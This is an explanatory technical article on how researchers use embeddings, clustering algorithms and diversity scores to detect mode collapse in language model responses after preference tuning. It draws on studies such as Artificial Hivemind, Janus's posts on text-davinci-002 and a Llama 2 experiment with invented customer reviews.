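# Clusters in the embeddings of language model responses, and what they show about mode collapse after preference tuning

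## Embeddings, training stages and mode collapse

A language model can word its replies to the same open question differently each time, but the replies may still contain the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. They plotted the 1,250 replies as points and saw two main regions, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

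Plots like this one have contributed to the wider claim that models tuned on human judgments of which answer is better concentrate on a few of the many acceptable answers, a failure known as mode collapse. To test this claim, researchers sample a set of answers to one prompt (a response pool), assign each answer a vector (an embedding), and look for groups among the vectors. Their choices at each step can change how varied the pool appears.

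### Sampling a response pool

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. For a token *i* with logit *uᵢ*, and a setting *T* called temperature, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An early draw affects everything after it, so fifty runs can all give different texts.

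Temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible next words. Suppose only "river", "thief" and "weaver" could follow "Time is a", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1.0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.6, they are 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03, so lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely word.

Most experiments also cut off the least likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales what remains. With *p* at 0.9 and a temperature of 1.0, "river" and "thief" together reach 0.91 in the example above, so "weaver" drops out and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. The paper proposed the cut because tens of thousands of very improbable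 tokens together turn up often enough to make a text incoherent, while a search for the most probable text tends to produce repetitive loops. The cut also reduces variety, because with *p* at 0.9 the choice is no longer random at any step where one token has at least 90% of the probability.

Sampling settings differ between studies, so similarity scores from one study are not directly comparable with those from another. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They used the same settings for every model, including one whose recommended temperature is 1.0, which makes comparisons within the study cleaner.

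### From a text to a vector

Counting identical strings would miss that "time is a river" and "time flows like a stream" express much the same idea. Sentence encoders are meant to detect this similarity. An encoder is a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The best-documented example is Sentence-BERT, which Reimers and Gurevych (2019) built from BERT, a network that encodes text but does not generate it. BERT produces one vector for each token, and Sentence-BERT by default averages these into a single vector for the whole input. Averaging alone works poorly, so the researchers trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs. People had labelled each pair by whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. A small classifier predicts the label from the two sentence vectors and their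 difference, and training adjusts the network's weights until the vectors carry enough information for that prediction.

Reimers and Gurevych then compared the similarity of the vectors with human ratings of how related two sentences are. Across seven datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.55 for plain averaged BERT vectors and 0.75 for the basic version of Sentence-BERT. However, which texts get similar vectors still depends on the training data. In another test, two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. The correlation was 0.74 when the training and test topics overlapped, but only 0.51 when the encoder was trained on two controversial topics and tested on a third. Responses in a pool are difficult to compare for a related reason, since they all share a topic and the relevant differences are finer.

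The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors *a* and *b* it equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If one answer has the vector (4, 3) and another has (3, 4), their dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A third text at (−3, 4) has a dot product of 0 with the first answer, so their similarity is 0. Doubling every number in a vector doesn't change its similarity to other vectors, because similarity depends only on direction. Some studies instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so higher values mean more variety.

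Jiang and colleagues embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Answers drawn at random from different prompts had an average similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, while answers from one model to one prompt averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Part of that gap arises because the answers respond to the same prompt, and much of the later dispute is about how large that part is.

What a cluster means also depends on whether the researcher embeds whole responses or single sentences. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had models invent customers who reviewed a coffee machine, and embedded each sentence of each review separately. In another experiment, he had models continue the words "Grace Hopper was" and embedded each continuation whole. When whole responses are embedded, each point is one answer, and a cluster is a set of similar answers. A review embedded sentence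 by sentence contributes several points, which may land in several clusters. Ten nearly identical reviews that all open with praise and close with a complaint about price could therefore form two clusters of sentences. The weakness of whole-response embeddings is that they compress topic, tone, format and idea into one vector.

A separate encoder computes these embeddings from the finished text, without using the hidden states, which are the internal vectors a language model computes as it writes. Researchers can therefore compare models from rival companies without access to their workings. However, a cluster shows only how one encoder arranges a set of texts, not that the language model stores its possible answers in separate groups. Repeating the analysis with a second encoder is a partial check. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial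 Hivemind?*, which repeated the metaphor experiment on newer models. The results from OpenAI's encoder and one from Google DeepMind agreed.

### The stages of training

The claim about mode collapse concerns what happens to a model after its initial training. That training produces a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A tuned model built on it named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. This difference complicates comparisons of diversity, because some of the variety in a base model's responses comes from text that nobody would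 accept as an answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The model learns the question-and-answer format and the range of styles in the example answers.

Preference tuning follows, and works on comparisons between whole answers. The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT:

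1. Contractors wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. This was the SFT stage.
2. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt. From rankings on 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer and expresses this as a single score.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

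*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced an alternative (DPO) that needs less compute. It trains the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and uses a cross-entropy loss, the same kind of loss as SFT.

The newest common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) placed it after SFT and DPO. The reward depends on whether the response passes a check, such as having the correct solution to a mathematics problem, instead of on a preference. No such check exists for a metaphor about time, so RLVR can affect metaphors only through training on other tasks.

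Developers do not all follow this order. According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training, and some are mergers of specialist models; Kimi K3, for example, combines nine. Models described as "aligned" can therefore have very different training histories. Mohammadi compared the base version of Llama 2 with its chat version, which had been through both SFT and several rounds of RLHF, so the comparison does not show which stage caused a difference. Model families with published intermediate versions allow a finer test. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released a version of the model from after each stage, along with variants called RL-Zero that went straight from the base model to RLVR.

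### Mode collapse and model collapse

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, a region where examples are common. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into images, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) traces the name to generators that should reproduce a distribution with many peaks but cover only a few of them. It also proves that, against a fixed discriminator, the optimal generator maps every input to whichever image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, a generator might, for example, produce many images that are different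 views of one dog.

In language models, mode collapse means that a model concentrates on a few of the many acceptable answers to a prompt. A model that always names the same president for 2006 has not collapsed, because the question has one right answer. Researchers can check a GAN for missing peaks by comparing its outputs with a set of real images, but nobody has a complete list of good metaphors about time. They have to use a substitute, such as the base model's answers or a collection of human ones, and "collapse" then means a shortfall relative to that substitute.

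Model collapse is a different problem from mode collapse, despite the similar name. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the term for the degradation that occurs when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. Rare kinds of text disappear first, or the distribution drifts away from the original. The remedy is also different. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping the earlier real and synthetic data in the training set prevented complete collapse. Mode collapse can appear in a single model, without a chain of generations. The two problems may still make each other worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that synthetic data in training sets could be one reason why models from different companies give such similar answers, though they did not test this.

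### One mass or several groups

Reports of mode collapse often describe a tuned model's answers as "clustered", which can mean two different patterns. Nearly all the embeddings may lie in a single tight group, perhaps with a few outliers, as they would if the model almost always compared time to a river. Or they may form several tight groups with empty space between them. A model that compared time only to rivers and weavers would produce two such groups.

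Answers that form separate clusters are less varied than widely scattered answers but more varied than answers that form a single mass. The appearance of clusters therefore indicates a loss of variety if the answers were scattered before, and a gain if they formed one mass. Mohammadi took distinct clusters in the chat model's answers as a sign of limited output because the base model's answers were more spread out.

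Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that the replies form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. They had a language model label what each of 750 new replies compared time to, without using embeddings. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the replies and weavers in 13.6%, alongside a long list of rarer comparisons. The researchers accept that the answers are concentrated, but describe them as one dominant answer with a tail of rarer ones. They argue that if the rarer answers already appear under the default prompt, a better prompt can bring out more of them, whereas two clusters with no tail would require a change to the model itself. The second claim is weaker than the first, because a new prompt may well draw out answers that never appeared under the old one.

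## How clusters are found and turned into a number

Embeddings have no group labels, so researchers either use a clustering algorithm to group them or a formula that summarises the whole set without grouping it. Depending on the method, the same answers can look like two clusters or like one common answer with a tail of rarer ones.

Two invented pools of 100 responses each make the differences easy to calculate. In both, any two responses that express the same idea have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and any two that express different ideas have a similarity of 0.7. Pool A has 50 responses that make a comparison to a river and 50 that make a comparison to a weaver. Pool B has 70 river responses and 30 others, each with a comparison that occurs nowhere else in the pool.

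### Algorithms that draw the groups

K-means is the simplest method, and the researcher has to set the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. The algorithm places *k* centres at random, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its embeddings, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It tries to make the groups compact, which means a low value of

inertia = Σⱼ Σᵢ |xᵢ − μⱼ|²

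where μⱼ is the centre of cluster *j* and the inner sum runs over the embeddings in that cluster. The outcome depends on the random starting positions, as Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, point out, so it is common to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result.

A bigger problem is that k-means returns *k* clusters whether or not the pool contains them. If *k* is 2, Pool A splits correctly into rivers and weavers. In Pool B, the split with the lowest inertia puts the 70 rivers in one cluster and all 30 single answers in the other, even though those 30 don't share an idea. Both pools then appear to have two clusters.

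Inertia can't settle the choice of *k*, because the best achievable inertia keeps falling as *k* rises and reaches zero when every response has its own centre. Researchers therefore look for a bend in the curve, or compute a silhouette score. For each response, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

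The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better separation. With cosine distance, every response in Pool A has *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, so each scores 0.67. In the two-cluster version of Pool B, the river responses also score 0.67, but the 30 single answers score 0, so checking the scores cluster by cluster would reveal that those answers don't form a real group. However, the silhouette score needs at least two clusters, so it cannot support the conclusion that a pool is a single cluster.

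HDBSCAN finds dense regions without needing *k*. It first lengthens the distances in sparse areas so that stray points do not connect separate groups. It then links responses that lie within a certain distance of each other and tracks how the linked groups split as that distance shrinks. A group that splits off counts as a cluster only if it has a minimum number of members. The algorithm keeps the clusters that are most stable as the distance changes and labels the remaining responses as noise.

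The minimum cluster size strongly affects the number of clusters found. Schaeffer and colleagues varied it on metaphors about twelve topics, with 750 responses per topic. The median number of clusters was 32.5 with a minimum of 5, 11.5 with a minimum of 15, and 4 with a minimum of 50. The setting also determines which ideas are too rare to count. With a minimum of 15 in a pool of 750, an idea that appears in fewer than 2% of responses cannot form a cluster, and the single answers in Pool B could not form one at any setting. HDBSCAN can also fail on a pool that forms one mass, because the common implementations do not by default return a single cluster containing every response. They may label every response as noise instead.

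Von Mises-Fisher (vMF) mixtures treat the responses as random draws from a few overlapping distributions. Researchers first scale every embedding to length 1, which leaves the cosine similarities unchanged and places all the embeddings on the surface of a sphere. A vMF distribution is the equivalent of a bell curve on that surface. Its density at a point *x* is

f(x) = C(κ) exp(κ μ · x)

where μ is the central direction, κ sets how tightly the points gather around it, and C(κ) makes the total probability 1. A mixture combines *K* of these distributions with different weights.

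Adding components always allows a fit that is at least as good, so researchers choose *K* with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

Here *L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture, *p* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of responses. The mixture with the lowest BIC is selected. In 128 dimensions, each extra component adds 129 parameters, so with 750 responses, an extra component lowers the BIC only if it raises ln *L* by more than 427. Unlike the silhouette score, BIC can select a single cluster.

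The weakness of this method is that it assumes each vMF component spreads equally in all directions around its centre, so the mixture may need several components to cover an elongated group. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the method can split groups too finely in high dimensions. The BIC minimum can also be poorly defined. In one of their checks, solutions with 32, 66 and 67 clusters had nearly the same BIC.

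The spectral eigengap method builds a network by linking each response to its nearest neighbours, with each link weighted by similarity. It then computes the graph Laplacian, *L = D − W*, where *W* holds the link weights and *D* holds each response's total link weight on its diagonal. If the network has three unconnected pieces, exactly three eigenvalues of this matrix are zero. If a few weak links join the pieces, those eigenvalues stay close to zero. The method therefore estimates the number of clusters by counting the small eigenvalues before the first large jump.

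The eigengap method works well when there is a clear jump in the eigenvalues, but when they rise smoothly, the largest gap may be an accident of the sample. The number of neighbours also affects the result. Schaeffer and colleagues linked each response to 20 others, so responses in a group of only 10 must have links outside it, and small groups tend to merge with larger ones. When they applied HDBSCAN, vMF mixtures and the eigengap to the metaphors, they relied only on the finding that all three gave more than two clusters. This agreement is useful, but all three methods start from the same embeddings, so any faults in the embeddings affect all three.

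### What a two-dimensional plot keeps and loses

Any two-dimensional plot of embeddings discards information. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and plots the responses along those two axes. Distances in a PCA plot can be shorter than those between the full embeddings but never longer, so a wide gap reflects a real difference, but two points that appear close together may be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out.

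The first two components often leave out much of the variance. In the metaphor pools of Schaeffer and colleagues, they accounted for 25% to 41% of it, depending on the topic and the encoder. It took 60 to 110 components to reach 90%.

In Pool B, for example, this can create a false cluster. The direction of greatest variance separates the 70 rivers from the 30 single answers, which all have exactly the same position along it. A PCA plot would therefore show a dense group of rivers and a looser group of single answers. In the full space, however, each single answer is as far from the other 29 as it is from the rivers.

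T-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) works differently. It tries to keep neighbours together instead of preserving distances. For each pair of responses, it computes how likely *j* is to be a neighbour of *i*:

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all responses other than *i*. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours each response has, and the algorithm adjusts σᵢ for each response to match it. The algorithm then computes a second set of neighbour probabilities from the points' positions in the plot, and moves the points until this set matches the original as closely as possible.

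Gaps in the plot are a poor measure of real distances because adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance leaves the formula's result unchanged. Each exponential is multiplied by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Squared distances of 0.2 within groups and 0.6 between them, as in Pool A, lead to the same plot as squared distances of 10.2 and 10.6. But the groups are well separated in the first case, with a silhouette score of 0.42 on ordinary distances, while in the second all the points are almost equally far apart and the score is 0.02.

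In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that for any clustered dataset, there is another with the same t-SNE plots but arbitrarily weak separation between clusters. They built such an "impostor" for a genetics dataset of 2,638 cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original. They also took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by about 1%, and got strikingly different plots. This matters for embeddings because distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal.

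The same paper proves that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others. In experiments, t-SNE often placed distant outliers inside the main clusters. This is a serious drawback for studies of mode collapse, where researchers also want to see the rare answers.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. Bergam and colleagues show that the converse fails, so islands in a t-SNE plot do not prove that the data contain clusters. t-SNE can also miss real clusters. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, present real datasets with strong clusters that t-SNE does not reveal, and report that real data often violate the assumptions behind such guarantees. Adjusting the settings did not solve the problem, because a better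 value of t-SNE's own objective can come with a worse picture of the clusters. Islands in a t-SNE plot are therefore a reason to test for clusters in the original dimensions, but their absence does not rule clusters out.

### From a pool to a score

Many studies skip the grouping step and report mean pairwise similarity, the average cosine over all pairs of different responses:

mean similarity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j

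A pool of 100 responses has 4,950 pairs. In Pool A, which has two equal groups, 2,450 pairs fall within a group and have a similarity of 0.9, while the other 2,500 have a similarity of 0.7, so the mean is 0.799. In Pool B, which has a dominant river group and a tail, 2,415 pairs fall within the river group, and the mean is 0.798. The score therefore barely distinguishes the two pools.

Rao's quadratic entropy, *Q*, is nearly the same quantity expressed as a distance:

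Q = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ))

This sum includes each response's distance to itself, which is zero, so the mean similarity equals 1 − *Qn*/(*n* − 1). *Q* is about 0.20 in both pools.

*Q* has the advantage of separating two kinds of repetition, one model repeating itself and different models resembling each other. As Schaeffer and colleagues explain, if several models contribute equal numbers of responses, the *Q* of the combined pool equals the average *Q* within each model plus the variance between the models' average embeddings. Suppose two models produced Pool A, which has a *Q* of 0.199. If one wrote all the rivers and the other all the weavers, each model would be repeating itself, and the total would consist of 0.098 within models and 0.101 between them. If each wrote 25 rivers and 25 weavers, both models would be more varied but would resemble each other, and the split would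 be 0.198 and 0.001.

The effective number of groups does need a grouping step. If the groups have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, their Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the effective number is exp(H), the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy. Pool A gives exactly 2. For Pool B, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 30 × 0.01 × 4.605 = 1.63, and exp(1.63) is 5.1. The effective number separates the two pools clearly, but only if the grouping is right. With the false two-cluster grouping from k-means, Pool B would score 1.8, below Pool A.

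The Vendi Score avoids this dependence by applying the same entropy formula to eigenvalues. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, give the definition. The researcher puts all the pairwise similarities in an *n* × *n* matrix *K*, divides it by *n*, and computes its eigenvalues λᵢ, which sum to 1. Then

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 when all responses have the same embedding and *n* when every pair has a similarity of zero. For Pool A, the eigenvalues are 0.801, 0.101 and 98 copies of 0.001. The first reflects what all the responses share, the second the difference between rivers and weavers, and the rest small variations within the groups. The entropy is 1.09 and the score is 2.96. For Pool B, the eigenvalues are 0.805, 0.039, 69 copies of 0.001 and 29 copies of 0.003, which gives a score of 3.61.

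The 98 smallest eigenvalues of Pool A hold only a tenth of the total but contribute more than 60% of the entropy, so its Vendi Score of about 3 does not mean that it has three groups. The order-2 Vendi Score, also known as RKE, equals 1 / Σ λᵢ² and gives such small eigenvalues far less weight. It is 1.5 for both pools, so unlike the original score, it does not distinguish them.

Effective rank resembles the Vendi Score but measures how responses vary around their average. The researcher subtracts the average embedding from each response's embedding, computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, divides them by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and takes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Without the subtraction, the result would equal the Vendi Score with cosine similarity, because the covariance and similarity matrices would have the same non-zero eigenvalues. What the responses have in common dominates the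 Vendi Score, and subtracting the average removes most of it. The effective rank is 19 for Pool A and 54 for Pool B.

Effective rank therefore counts the directions in which responses differ, regardless of how large the differences are. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared twelve topics, metaphors about time were the least varied by within-model *Q* but among the most varied by effective rank, because the small variations around the river answer pointed in many directions. They also report the participation ratio, (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², which uses the same covariance eigenvalues but is less sensitive to the smallest ones.

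The table gives all these scores for the two pools and for ten-response versions in the same proportions. One version has two groups of 5, and the other has one group of 7 and 3 single answers.

| Score | Pool A, 100 responses | Pool B, 100 responses | Pool A, 10 responses | Pool B, 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Rao's *Q* | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
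| Effective number of groups | 2.0 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Vendi Score | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Order-2 Vendi Score | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Effective rank | 19 | 54 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Participation ratio | 3.8 | 17.5 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

### Four aspects of collapse

The scores disagree because a pool can collapse in four separate ways. It can have fewer groups, one group can take a larger share of the responses, the responses within each group can become more alike, or the groups can move closer together. Changing one aspect of Pool A at a time shows how each score changes.

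| Pool | Mean pairwise similarity | Effective number | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 0.80 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Four groups of 25 instead of two of 50 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Shares of 90 and 10 instead of 50 and 50 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Similarity within groups of 0.95 instead of 0.9 | 0.82 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Similarity between groups of 0.5 instead of 0.7 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Mean similarity and the Vendi Score respond to all four, so a change in either does not show which one caused it. In this example, slightly more uniform wording within each group lowers the Vendi Score more than a shift from an even split to a 90/10 split. The effective number depends only on the number of groups and their shares, so it would not change if a model kept both ideas in the same shares but began to phrase each one the same way every time.

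Su and colleagues studied this problem on a larger scale. They divided diversity into variety (the number of groups), balance (the groups' relative sizes) and disparity (how far apart the groups are). For each component, they built sequences of five datasets in which only that component changed, then checked whether 21 embedding-based measures ranked the datasets correctly. Each dataset contained 10,000 items, either simulated vectors or sentences from Wikipedia. No measure responded to only one component.

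Mean pairwise distance, the most common measure, did well on the simulated data, but its average correlation with the correct order fell by about half on the Wikipedia sentences. The researchers advise against using it. Graph entropy was the best overall. It turns each item's distances to all the others into shares and adds up the entropies of those shares. Its average correlation on the Wikipedia sentences was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score.

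The ranking may not carry over to response pools. The Wikipedia sentences covered 10 to 50 topics, whereas a response pool has only one. The benchmark included no texts longer than a sentence, and the results for some measures changed with the encoder. Even without the benchmark, there is a case against relying on mean similarity alone, because it does not distinguish Pools A and B, which differ greatly in shape.

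### Sample size and response length

Larger samples reveal more groups. A model that gives a certain answer 2% of the time has a 72% chance of never giving it in 16 responses, and a 36% chance in 50. The effective number can grow with sample size for the same reason. If a model produced 70% rivers and 30% answers that never repeat, its effective number would be 2.6 with 10 responses, 5.1 with 100 and 10.2 with 1,000, with no change in its behaviour.

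The clustering algorithm also affects how many clusters are found. With BIC, the benefit of an extra cluster grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number, so larger pools tend to yield more clusters. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced a pool of 2,150 time metaphors to 750, the number of clusters selected by BIC fell from 42 to between 16 and 18. The smaller pools also came from 15 models instead of 43, which may account for part of the drop. For HDBSCAN, a minimum cluster size of 15 responses is 2% of a pool of 750 but 30% of a pool of 50.

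Small samples make group shares less certain. If the true share of the most common answer is 70%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 16 responses and 5 with 100. Tightness and separation are easier to compare across sample sizes, because the average similarity within or between groups does not tend to rise or fall as the pool grows. Rao's *Q* is slightly too low in small pools, by about 6% with 16 responses, because it includes the zero distance between each response and itself.

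The Vendi Score depends more heavily on sample size. It ranges from 1 to the number of responses, so its maximum is 16 for the 16 answers per prompt that Karouzos and colleagues collected. Ospanov and Farnia prove that, with cosine similarity, a sample on the order of the embedding's dimension is enough for the score to settle near its long-run value. In their test on images with 768-dimensional embeddings, the score had almost settled with a sample of 5,000 images. Pools of 16 or 50 responses are far smaller, so their Vendi Scores are comparable only with those of other pools of the same size. The order-2 version settles faster, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any similarity function. Measures that add up contributions from every response, including graph entropy, also grow with the size of the pool.

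The effects of response length are harder to predict. Longer answers often contain more shared material, such as a polite opening or an explanation of the metaphor, which can make all the embeddings more similar. Suppose the shared text adds the same vector to every embedding in Pool A, and this vector is equal in length to each original embedding and at right angles to it. Similarity within groups then rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and similarity between groups rises from 0.7 to 0.85. Mean similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the Vendi Score drops from 3.0 to 1.9, even though the pool still contains the same two ideas in the same proportions.

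Length can also change which responses are grouped together. A long response may offer several metaphors, and its single embedding will lie somewhere between them. If one model writes a sentence and another writes three paragraphs, a clustering algorithm may group the responses by format instead of by idea.

Evidence on the size of these effects is limited. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their metaphor prompt in five ways, which gave median response lengths between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original. Across the 60 combinations of wording and topic, longer responses tended to have smaller gains in *Q* within models (rank correlation −0.43). This is consistent with the idea that shared text raises similarity, but each new wording also asked for a different kind of metaphor, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

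## The Llama 2 experiment that found four clusters

Forum posts about OpenAI's models in 2022 and 2023 spread the claim that tuned language models keep returning to a few fixed answers. Mohammadi took two ideas from this discussion, mode collapse and attractor states, and used embeddings to look for both in Llama 2. The forum posters disagreed about which part of the tuning was responsible, and his study also leaves that question open.

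### Attractors in OpenAI's models

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher Janus compared two models that OpenAI offered to the public at the time: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, even at a temperature of 1.0, saying that there is no one answer. Many of the reply's tokens had a probability above 99%.

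Janus also asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Across similar prompts, the tuned model's top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% if every number were equally likely. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 produced a fairly flat distribution.

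A low temperature also makes answers repetitive, so tuning might only have lowered the effective temperature. If so, raising it should restore the variety. Janus saw little change at 1.4. At 1.9 the text still followed the usual reply at first, but soon broke down into nonsense. The softmax formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the top token's logit is 8 above those of ten sensible alternatives and 18 above those of 30,000 nonsensical tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, the top token has a probability of 99.6%. At 1.9 it falls to 29%, but the sensible alternatives together get only 4% and the nonsensical tokens get 67%.

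Janus called the repeated replies attractors, meaning states that a system tends towards from many starting points. To test the idea, Janus edited the reply about bugs partway through and let text-davinci-002 continue at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. After a small edit, the reply still ended by leaving the matter to each individual. A larger edit inserted a claim that some people naively mistake shadows for substance, and the last sentence was still identical to the original. Further edits eventually produced a different ending, in which bugs are probably real. Janus found no comparable attractors in davinci, even at low temperatures. These were hand-picked examples with one continuation each, so they don't show how often the model returns to the same ending.

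Janus heard about the most extreme case in the post from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano said the company had accidentally tuned a model too hard to produce positive sentiment, and that its continuation of any story ended up at a wedding party.

### The dispute over the cause

Janus originally blamed RLHF for the behaviour of text-davinci-002. Eleven days later, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), Janus reported that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. A comment under the correction summarised OpenAI's description of the method, a form of supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use RLHF to train the later text-davinci-003. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, a comparison by the data-labelling company Scale, gives the same account of the two models.

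The correction did not fully rule out RLHF. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those models, but if some had been through RLHF, fine-tuning on their outputs could have passed on its effects.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) tested the newer model. Text-davinci-003 showed no preference for 97, and across four random-number prompts, the base model's probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the tuned models. The post also revisited a story that text-davinci-002 kept ending by having the narrator walk out. Davinci ended it the same way in six of its first ten completions, but this check is weak because it used a temperature of only 0.3. After readers pointed out that davinci was not the base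 of either tuned model, the author added the correct one, code-davinci-002, to the random-number comparison.

One commenter objected that single-token probabilities could miss the kind of collapse that users notice. A model's stories might all end at a wedding, even if their plots differ and each next word is quite uncertain. The commenter suggested embedding whole samples and checking how they clustered. The post's author had already tried this with OpenAI's embeddings but gave up because similar completions seemed to be far apart.

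### One hundred invented customers

In 2024, Mohammadi used the same general approach with a different encoder, a version of Sentence-BERT that produces 384-dimensional vectors. He compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, both at a temperature of 1.0.

In the first of three experiments, each model invented 100 customers for a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. Each customer had a name, a gender, an age, a nationality, an ethnicity and a Myers-Briggs personality type, and wrote a review.

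| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | Many, led by American, British and German | American, Chinese and a few Mexican |
| Personality types | All 16 | 6 |
| Ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35, most often 32 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Nearly all female |
| Average review length | 109 characters | 457 characters |
| Sentiment of reviews (−1 to +1) | −0.75 to +0.97 | Almost all near +1 |
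| Clusters of review sentences | 14 | 6 |

The customer attributes are the strongest evidence in the study. Personality types can be counted without an encoder, a clustering algorithm or a plot, and a drop from 16 types to 6 in a sample of 100 is hard to attribute to chance. The main limitation is that the counts come from one prompt, and Mohammadi notes that a prompt's wording can strongly affect the attributes a model generates.

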